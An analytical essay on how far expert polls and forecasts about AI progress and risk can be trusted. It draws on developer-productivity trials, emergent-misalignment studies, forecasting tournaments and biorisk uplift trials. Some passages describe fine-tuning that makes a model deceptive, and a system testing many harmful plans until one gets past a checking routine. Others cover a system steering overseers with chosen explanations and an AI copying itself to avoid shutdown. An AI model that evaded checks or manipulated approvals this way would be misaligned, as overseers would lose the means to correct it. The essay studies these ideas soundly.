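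Polls about AI rely on at least three abilities: knowing how current systems behave, predicting the result of a new experiment, and forecasting how fast the field will advance. An expert can have any one of these without the others.

### Judging the tools they use

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether programmers can tell if AI tools save them time. It studied 16 experienced developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers, at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task.

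The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use it. Afterwards, they still thought it had saved them 20% of their time.

Kahneman and Klein's second condition suggests why experience didn't correct the developers. A developer who finishes a task in 90 minutes with AI learns how long it took, but not how long it would have taken without AI. Their forecasts fit this explanation. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, so they had a good idea of which tasks would be long.

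The developers also had some idea of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they predicted the largest time savings (a third or more), and the smaller the predicted saving, the greater the slowdown. If polled, these developers could have given useful answers about which tasks suited AI best, but most would have said confidently and wrongly that AI saved them time.

The result applies only to a narrow setting, in which the projects were large and mature, averaging over a million lines of code, and the developers knew them well, which left less for AI to contribute. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could have been very small, but even 2% would have been far from the 24% time saving the developers expected.

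METR (2026) tried to update the finding with newer tools, in an experiment that began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, AI now cut task time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

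METR considers these estimates unreliable because some developers refused to take part rather than do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The experiment therefore probably missed much of the work on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some people off. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

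If METR is right, the belief that AI saves experienced developers time may have been false in early 2025 and true a year later, without the developers getting any better at judging it. Anyone citing a poll about current systems should therefore check when respondents answered and which systems they had used.

### Predicting an experiment

Before publishing the first trial, Becker and colleagues also asked outsiders to predict its result. They gave 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, some from leading AI companies, detailed information about the design and the projects, and offered each up to $50 for an accurate answer, or up to $100 in about a third of cases. On average, the economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and the machine-learning experts 38%. Both groups were less accurate than the developers.

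The two professions' average forecasts were almost identical, but they may not have been independent. Both groups could read the same earlier research, including experiments in which AI had cut the time for coding tasks by 56% and 21%. Those tasks were artificial. In the first experiment, programmers built a very basic web server, a job that probably resembles many examples in the models' training data. Experts who relied on such results would have expected a saving between the two figures, and another hundred economists would probably have made the same error. The 88 forecasts are also very weak evidence of how often experts are wrong, because they all concern a single experiment.

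Engineers have also failed to predict how a model would behave after fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) explains that they normally expect fine-tuning to change how the model performs the task in question and little else. But when researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on nothing but insecure computer code, it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

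*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict that fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data can make it misaligned in unrelated settings. The organisers recorded their plans before collecting answers, so they could not choose an analysis afterwards to make the experts look foolish. The paper takes the failure as a sign that researchers poorly understand what models learn from training. The survey is more relevant to disputes about AI behaviour than forecasts of how long programming takes are. The experts' expectation was reasonable for ordinary fine-tuning but wrong in this unusual case.

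Later experiments gave mixed results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that training GPT-4o on insecure code again increased misaligned behaviour on all six sets of test questions, with the largest increase, 23 percentage points, on deception. But it cites researchers who found no such effect in Qwen3-32B. An expert who had predicted that this training would not change behaviour elsewhere would have been wrong about GPT-4o and right about Qwen3-32B. In the experiments for *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the effect depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. A few well-behaved examples at first appeared to remove the misalignment almost at once, but the researchers later found that differences in response length largely explained the improvement.

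### Choosing the better research idea

The trial and the survey are also well known partly because their results surprised experts, so a list of famous failures makes experts look worse than they are. To estimate how often experts are right, researchers need to ask them to predict the results of many experiments that weren't chosen for being surprising.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two methods for getting round a model's safety training, and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. They recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 pairs about language models. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each pair, and about two-thirds of them had published on their assigned topic. The majority vote was correct for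 22 pairs (48.9%), about the rate expected from guessing.

With only 45 pairs, a score this low would not be very unusual even if the experts' majority votes were right 60% of the time in the long run. Wen and colleagues also describe the pairs as a challenging subset, and researchers seldom run an experiment when everybody can guess the result. The result suggests that experts know little about which idea will win a close contest, but it doesn't show that they know nothing about which ideas work.

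When Wen and colleagues counted only the most accurate researcher on each topic, the score rose to 60%. But they chose these researchers after seeing the results. Topics averaged nine pairs, and if five people guess at random on nine pairs, the best scorer will get just over six right on average, or 69%. The 60% is therefore no evidence that any of the researchers had special skill.

Their agreement was equally unimpressive. On average, a researcher's answer matched the majority's 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote helps to make the majority. If a newspaper had reported only that three-quarters of experts agreed on each prediction, readers could not have known that the predictions were worthless.

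Wen and colleagues also trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs and their results. Before this training, the model did no better than guessing. Afterward, it chose correctly for 29 of the same 45 pairs and for 77% of the full set of 1,585. Its advantage over the experts on the 45 pairs could partly be luck, but its result on the full set could not, so there must be some cues to the better idea that the experts had not learned to use. Kahneman and Klein describe the same pattern in other fields. When cues are weak, a statistical method often beats people because it detects the cues and applies them consistently. A researcher who sees a few dozen results a year, many of them months after choosing the idea, has little chance to learn such cues.

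### Forecasting the pace of progress

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The table shows the probabilities the two groups had given to what actually happened in AI.

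| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts came closer on every question. Likelihood ratios measure how strongly this suggests that the experts understood AI progress better. On the Olympiad question, the experts gave the actual outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65, but this overstates the evidence because the outcomes were not independent. Language models improved faster than expected, which raised all the scores at once.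 The evidence is closer to one test than to four, so a ratio between 2 and 4 is more reasonable.

The experts may also have done better simply because they were more optimistic about technology. They also expected more progress than the superforecasters on climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate. For example, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. People who choose to work on a technology may tend to believe in it, which helps their forecasts when it advances quickly and harms them when it doesn't.

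Across all 38 questions, the experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as the superforecasters. Individuals in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule. For questions of this kind, a poll is more useful than a single expert's forecast, but extending the trend in past results may be as useful as a poll.

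#### The ESPAI and mathematics

The 2024 ESPAI contains an even larger miss. Its median estimate of when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published its models' solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Benjamin Todd, who has long expected rapid AI progress, had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did predict it in July 2025, but Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

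Milestones that AI reaches early give a one-sided picture of how accurate forecasts are. An early arrival shows immediately that the forecast was too slow, but an equally large error in the other direction can go undetected for decades. If researchers predict 2054 for an achievement that takes until 2082, nobody can confirm the error until 2054 has passed. A fairer test would take every milestone whose median forecast date has passed and count how many have happened. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about half should have.

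This doesn't excuse the forecast about mathematics. A researcher who gives an event an even chance of happening by 2054 could still allow a small chance that it happens within two years, but that defence can't be counted separately for each of the 1,580 researchers. Most of them probably misjudged how soon skill at problems with known answers would carry over to problems without them. Todd says he expected a larger gap between the two.

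#### Forecasters who came closer

Some groups predicted AI results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had heard of the survey through a newsletter or social media.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
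| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-Bench Verified was too high. About three-quarters of the forecasters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. The group's forecasts of revenue and public opinion were less accurate. Epoch AI suggests this was partly because there was less good data to extrapolate from. That fits Kahneman and Klein's account, since new benchmark scores appear every few weeks and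 give anyone who follows them regular practice and feedback.

Todd's review covers about 18 months of forecasts by several groups. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. A forecaster who assumed that whatever these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

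As a member of LEAP, Todd forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He says his forecast was too low partly because progress had sped up in 2024 and he had placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says he also misread the benchmarks, where a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first rise as a gain of two points will expect the next gain to be two points too.

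Many of these misses may come from a single mistake. Forecasters who were slow to accept the faster trend would have underestimated scores in mathematics, coding and many other subjects. Even people who follow the field closely can keep making this mistake. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how a mid-January forecast of the length of software tasks AI can complete already looked clearly too low by early March.

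Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is well supported for benchmarks, mathematics and company revenue over a short period of rapid progress, but not for every consequence of AI.

### Why errors about pace don't settle the risk

People who fear AI could argue that experts who underestimated its progress have probably also underestimated its dangers. The tournament seems to offer an example. The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, the figure the Irish Times quoted, while the experts' was 3%, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. Structured debate between the two groups hardly narrowed the gap. Since the superforecasters' predictions of AI progress were less accurate than the experts', perhaps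 we should side with the experts on risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks. This is weak evidence against the argument, because the accuracy scores covered subjects such as hydrogen and carbon capture as well as AI, and the groups' scores differed so little that any link to risk estimates would be hard to detect. Epoch AI found that among its 421 forecasters, most of whom were very worried about AI, those who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later.

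A better objection comes from splitting the risk into two parts. If only a very powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, then for any deadline

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe, given powerful AI)

where each probability is for the period before the deadline. Benchmark results bear mainly on the first part. Suppose an expert in 2022 gave powerful AI a 30% chance by 2050, and catastrophe a 10% chance if it arrived, for a total risk of 3%. After four years of rapid progress, the expert raises the first figure to 80%. If the second stays at 10%, the total becomes 8%.

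But the second figure could change. Faster progress is a reason to raise it, because it leaves less time to develop safeguards and pass laws. LEAP's experts seem to accept similar reasoning, since their median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was five times as high under rapid progress to 2030 as under slow progress. But someone who had expected systems as capable as today's to cause a disaster should lower the figure, because these systems now exist and the disaster hasn't happened. If the expert lowers it to 3%, the total falls to 2.4%, less than it was in 2022.

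It also matters whether a question has a deadline. The ESPAI's general question about extinction or disempowerment has none. If a respondent was already 95% sure that powerful AI would arrive eventually, learning that it will come in 2030 and not 2060 could raise their answer by at most about a twentieth, unless they also changed their estimate of the risk once it arrives.

An expert's errors about the pace of AI progress are a reason to give that expert's risk estimate less weight, because they suggest the expert misunderstood something about AI. The errors don't show whether the estimate was too high or too low. Someone who underestimated how quickly models would learn mathematics may have been too complacent about how those models would behave, or too afraid of what would happen once they learned it.

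Epoch AI's forecasters came closest to predicting danger when they forecast the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. They gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the level for autonomy would, and both did. They gave only a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, which also happened. However, these levels measure what a model could do or help someone do, so a model can reach a high level without ever harming anybody.

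## Agreement that a system can be built is not agreement that it is dangerous

A model that could help someone make a biological weapon does no harm until somebody wants the weapon, gets past the safeguards and produces one that works. Most risk claims about AI describe a series of steps like this. A feasibility claim covers only the first step, building the system, so experts can agree that a system can be built and still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

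A general version of the chain has five links. Someone builds a system capable of causing a catastrophe (B), and someone deploys it where it could (D). The system behaves in the feared way, either on its own or because a user makes it (F). The safeguards fail to stop it (S), and serious harm follows (H). If all of this has to happen before a given deadline, the probability of the whole chain is

P(B) × P(D | B) × P(F | B, D) × P(S | B, D, F) × P(H | B, D, F, S)

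where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose two experts fill in the figures like this:

| Link | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds the system | 90% | 90% |
| Someone deploys it | 80% | 80% |
| It behaves in the feared way | 50% | 10% |
| The safeguards fail | 50% | 10% |
| Serious harm follows | 40% | 10% |
| Whole chain | 7.2% | 0.072% |

The first expert's total is a hundred times the second's, although they never differ by more than a factor of five on any one link. A pollster who asked only about building and deployment would report that they agree completely. The two could easily come from the opposing clusters in Field's survey, with the first expecting AI systems to develop drives of their own and the second expecting them to remain tools.

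This kind of multiplication goes wrong if people forget that each figure assumes the earlier steps have happened. An expert may think that safeguards generally fail one time in ten, but the fourth figure is the chance that they fail against a system that is already misbehaving and may be good at getting round them. If the right figure is 60%, an answer of 10% makes the total six times too small. The formula also covers only one route to catastrophe, and others would add to the risk. Multiplying many steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Someone who cautiously answers 50% at each of ten steps gets a total of about 0.1%.

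Different links call for different knowledge.

| Link | Biological weapon | Dopamine drip | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built | Can a model guide someone through making a virus? | Can anyone build a superintelligence? | AI engineering |
| Deployed | Who will get access to it? | Will anyone put it in charge of human happiness? | Economics, politics |
| Feared behaviour | Will anyone use it to attempt an attack? | Will it choose the drip? | Experiments on models; for misuse, security |
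| Safeguards fail | Will it answer, and will a DNA supplier fill the order? | Will the plan get past the checking routine? | Computer security, engineering, regulation |
| Serious harm | Will the virus spread? | Could it drug everyone before anyone stopped it? | Biology, public health, emergency planning |

Engineers know most about the first link. They also know something about the third and fourth, at least for systems like those they have tested, but they learn little from their work about elections or epidemics. Some poll questions keep these links separate. When Grace and colleagues asked when AI could do each of 39 tasks, they defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, and told respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to.

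Other questions combine likelihood and severity. In the same survey, 73% of respondents thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario might cause concern because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that their results cannot show which.

### Whether a checking routine would hold

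Suppose a thousand engineers agree that they could write Loosemore's checking routine, which would compare an AI's plans with what its programmers say they intended. Their agreement would be good evidence that the routine can be built, but several other things would have to be true before the routine could prevent the dopamine drip.

The developers would have to leave the routine switched on, even if waiting for approval made their product slower than a competitor's. The routine would also have to flag the drip for approval. A system that asked permission for every small step would be unusable, so it would need a rule for deciding which plans to refer to the programmers, and they could get that rule wrong too. The programmers would also have to understand what they were approving. If the system were much more capable than they were, its own summary might be the only account of the plan they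 could follow.

Loosemore answered the brain-rewiring objection by saying that the AI would have to ask before rewiring anyone. This works well for brain surgery but less well for persuasion, because every request for approval includes some explanation. A system could choose explanations that lead people to a particular answer, without ever taking a separate action that needed permission.

Testing can settle some of this. If the routine handles 10,000 test cases without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.03%, because at any higher rate at least one failure would have been very likely. But this applies only to cases like the ones tested. Loosemore quotes Yudkowsky's example of programmers who train an AI to recognise smiling faces and produce more of them. The AI works well during development, but once it is powerful enough, it fills the galaxy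 with microscopic smiley faces, which its classifier also counts as smiles. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because the AI could not make such faces during development.

A low failure rate also gives little protection against a system that searches for the failures. Suppose the routine stops 99.9% of harmful plans. It will almost always stop a system that produces one harmful plan by accident. But suppose a system tests up to 10,000 harmful plans against the routine and carries out the first that passes. If the routine's failures are independent, the chance that the system finds a plan that passes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

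Loosemore and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether a superintelligence would search in this way. Loosemore expects it to welcome the check because it knows that its reasoning can go wrong, and he even predicts that it would move the checking code to the most secure place in its design. Yudkowsky thinks the check is one more condition for the system to satisfy, and that the system may do so in a way nobody intended. Engineers' agreement that they can write the code is compatible with either view.

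Loosemore thinks his opponents imagine a rigid, logic-based machine. He fairly points out that nobody has ever built one with general intelligence, so there are no examples from which to declare its behaviour inevitable. But there are also no examples to support his own prediction that such a machine would notice the flaw in its design and make itself safe. He prefers a design that weighs many weak constraints at once, and he counts human beings as about seven billion examples of it. People do show that such a mind can take context into account, but also that it can know it is fallible and still override everybody's objections.

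Even if every engineer answered no, that would not settle the dispute either. If nobody could write a reliable routine, nobody might ever build a superintelligence, or it might still not be inclined to drug anyone.

### What researchers expect of AI systems in 2043

The ESPAI came closest to polling researchers directly about AI behaviour in 2023, when it asked how likely each of eleven traits was to appear in "at least some" of the most advanced AI systems of 2043. Between 649 and 667 people answered for each trait. Grace and colleagues report that 82% thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% that some would frequently behave in ways that surprise people. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median answer fell below "even chance" (40–60%). Respondents were far from certain about any of the traits, with no more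 than 55% choosing "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any one of them.

The 82% result gives Yudkowsky's supporters little help, because finding unexpected ways to reach a goal includes welcome surprises as well as terrible ones. A dopamine drip would be an unexpected way to make people happy, but so would a new antidepressant. The result also doesn't show whether the system would stop when its programmers objected. Loosemore's supporters could cite the result on power, but an answer just below even chance still allows a substantial chance of the behaviour they consider absurd.

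The phrase "at least some" matters too, because one badly trained model from one careless company would be enough to make the statement true. It also makes good behaviour easier to predict. The median respondent gave an even chance that at least some systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. Asked separately whether users of typical systems in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for the systems' choices, the median respondent answered "unlikely". We cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the extra fifteen years and how much from changing "typical" to "at least some". Either answer counts against checking a system by relying on its own account of its plans.

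Another question was even more similar to the dopamine drip. Respondents read the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system may pursue a goal that does not quite match human values, and that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", like King Midas or someone who finds a genie in a lamp. They then said whether the argument points at an important problem. According to AI Impacts, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 32% called it moderately important. The remaining 14% said it was unimportant or not a real problem.

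This is evidence against the idea that AI researchers find such worries ridiculous, which matters because Loosemore wanted the field to repudiate the scenarios. It is much weaker evidence that the scenarios will happen. An architect can consider fire one of the most important problems in building design without expecting a particular building to burn down. Most respondents (57%) rated the problem harder than other problems in AI, but they were evenly split on whether it was more valuable to work on today (31%) or less (30%).

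Russell also argues that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to acquire resources. If most respondents had accepted this and expected sufficiently capable systems by 2043, they should have rated power-seeking as likely. Many may have accepted only the part of his argument about badly specified goals, or thought 2043 was too early. The questionnaire had no separate questions about the steps of the argument.

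### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to find out where on the chain people disagree. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Both groups read, debated online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

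| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The groups gave almost the same probability for powerful AI, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. If only such an AI could cause the catastrophe, dividing each group's final risk estimate by its estimate for powerful AI gives the implied chance of catastrophe once powerful AI exists. That chance is about 0.13% for the sceptics and about 23% for the concerned group, some 170 times as high. Dividing medians is only a rough guide to what individuals thought,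 but practically all of the gap must come from disagreement about what happens after powerful AI exists.

Even their agreement about what developers will build was limited. Some sceptics doubted that an AI good at mental work could do much damage without strong physical abilities, or expected a long tail of jobs that would still need people. The groups' forecasts of when AI would replace humanity as the main force in the world differed by four centuries. A poll about powerful AI alone would not have shown this difference, because participants could agree about one kind of AI while expecting a more dangerous kind at very different times.

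Rosenberg and colleagues identify other sources of the groups' disagreement, including how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how well society would respond, and how hard it would be for even an advanced AI to kill every living person. Machine-learning experience helps in judging the first, but the others depend more on politics, biology and how widely people are spread across the world.

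The debate had little effect on either group's estimates. The sceptics' median rose by 0.02 percentage points. The concerned group's fell by five points, but three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Those three had changed their minds about how society would respond, but not because a sceptic had persuaded them. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

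Participants also looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Questions about many advances in AI's abilities, and about its near-term economic effects, were even less useful. Sceptics said they would respond more to demonstrations of harmful power-seeking or to the development of lethal technologies, both of which bear on later links.

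The participants also disagreed about how to set out the chain of events. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's project summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, noticed that the concerned group's account of its own position began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' summary of that position left this claim out. If survival depends on five things that each have a 90% chance of going right given the earlier ones, humanity's chance is only 59%. If catastrophe depends on five things that each have a 10% chance given the earlier ones, the risk is one in 100,000. Both calculations are valid, so the disagreement is over which events are necessary for which outcome.

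Some sceptics who gave low estimates still took the risk seriously. One called the overall risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes", and another thought policy should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. The study also defined catastrophe more narrowly than the ESPAI did, counting only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed below one million or annual world output stayed below $1 trillion. Everyone would still be alive under the dopamine drip, so it would count only if it kept output that low.

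The study shows that two groups can spend weeks on the same evidence, agree that powerful AI is coming, and still differ more than a hundredfold in their estimates of the danger. It cannot show how common either view is, because the organisers chose people for their disagreement.

### From a virology test to an epidemic

Individual links are easier to check in biology, because researchers can test some of them. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated how large language models (LLMs) would affect the risk of an epidemic. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if an AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments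 that have gone wrong.

Most participants thought AI would not reach that score until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey, so they were off by at least five years.

An expert who put the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if AI passed the test, had already allowed for some chance of early success. That chance can have been no more than 20%, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Learning that AI had passed should therefore have surprised the expert, and might have raised the estimate a good deal. But it might also have suggested that the test was easier than it looked, or less relevant to making a weapon, so we can't conclude that the experts should now put the risk at 1.5%.

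Something like this may have happened. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked a different group of 77 forecasters to estimate the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They answered after o3 had matched the virologists, yet their median was still 0.3%. Some may not have known about o3, and the definition was slightly broader because it also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Still, the earlier conditional forecast was a poor guide to what forecasters would say once the condition had been met.

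A high score on a written test also doesn't show that a model can help a beginner in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help beginners. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned half to use the internet only, and half to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the models' usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, the novices worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus not known to cause disease.

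Four of those with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of those without (6.6%). The 77 forecasters had predicted a quite different result.

| Median forecast of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were the furthest off. Like experts in many fields, they may have forgotten how hard it is for someone who has never done it. But a person can misjudge how difficult a job is and still judge fairly well how much a tool helps, and the virologists may have done so. Their medians imply that models would raise the success rate by about a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double. Hong and colleagues estimated from all five tasks in the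 trial that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. With only 17 virologists and so few successes in the trial, this comparison is a hint at most.

The trial is weak evidence that models gave no help at all. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people in either group succeeded, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They would have found no significant difference 64% of the time if models doubled the odds, and at least 95% of the time if models had no effect, which is only about 1.5 times as often. Their combined estimate ranged from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with a slight hindrance or a large benefit.

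The researchers also saw signs of a modest benefit from the models. Novices with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages monitored, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

Even a decisive result would have covered only part of what an attack requires. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain, and simplified some of the tasks. Participants did not have to combine the steps into a complete project, let alone make a dangerous virus, release it and start an epidemic. The trial also did not test whether models help trained biologists. The models it used are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the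 worst case.

Forecasters seem to have understood that they had learned about only one step toward an outbreak. Three months later, 65 of them saw the results and answered again. Parry and colleagues report that 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They lowered their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus by much more. Asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, they put the outbreak risk at 0.7%, so they associated a fivefold difference in laboratory success with only about twice the risk.

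A model of all the steps from capability to harm can give more weight to a single step. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza, and if a study of operational risk also gave significant results. That would mean about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of roughly two million deaths per epidemic. Even a small probability can therefore justify expensive precautions.

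Precautions can also stop a capability from leading to harm. In the institute's earlier study, experts put the epidemic risk at 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against users who try to get round the safety training, and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These experts believed both that the capability was dangerous and that safeguards could remove most of the added danger, but a newspaper could quote just one of those views.

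The studies show that experts erred in opposite directions on two closely related questions. They thought AI would take much longer than it did to match virologists on a test, but they expected the models of 2025 to help beginners in the laboratory much more than the trial could detect. Adjusting all their forecasts to correct for underestimating AI would have made the second error worse.

### Risk under slow and rapid progress

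The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, has more of the expertise needed to judge the later links than a survey of AI authors does. When it began in 2025, it included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 specialists in AI policy, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Its organisers ask for numerical forecasts with written reasons and plan to continue until 2028, so they will be able to score many of the forecasts.

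In the panel's first three waves, the different kinds of expert gave similar forecasts. Comparisons between them showed a statistically significant difference 7.8% of the time, when chance alone would produce about 5%. But these comparisons covered questions about AI's progress and adoption, so they don't show that an economist and a computer scientist would agree about whether safeguards will fail.

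In the ninth wave of its survey, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to assume a particular rate of AI progress to 2030 and estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Under slow progress, AI remains a capable assistant, while under rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's estimate of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
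|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress amounts to setting the probability of the first link close to 100%. Even then, the median expert saw a 90% chance of getting through the century without such a catastrophe. An expert can therefore expect extraordinarily capable machines within four years without expecting disaster. Expecting slow progress is also compatible with putting the risk at 2%, which is alarming when the outcome is more than 800 million deaths.

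The relative difference between the columns is largest in 2030, at about twelvefold, and later settles at fivefold. The narrowing makes sense because AI that advances slowly until 2030 may still advance rapidly afterwards. The median expert attributed about 30% of the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI under slow progress, and about 67% under rapid progress.

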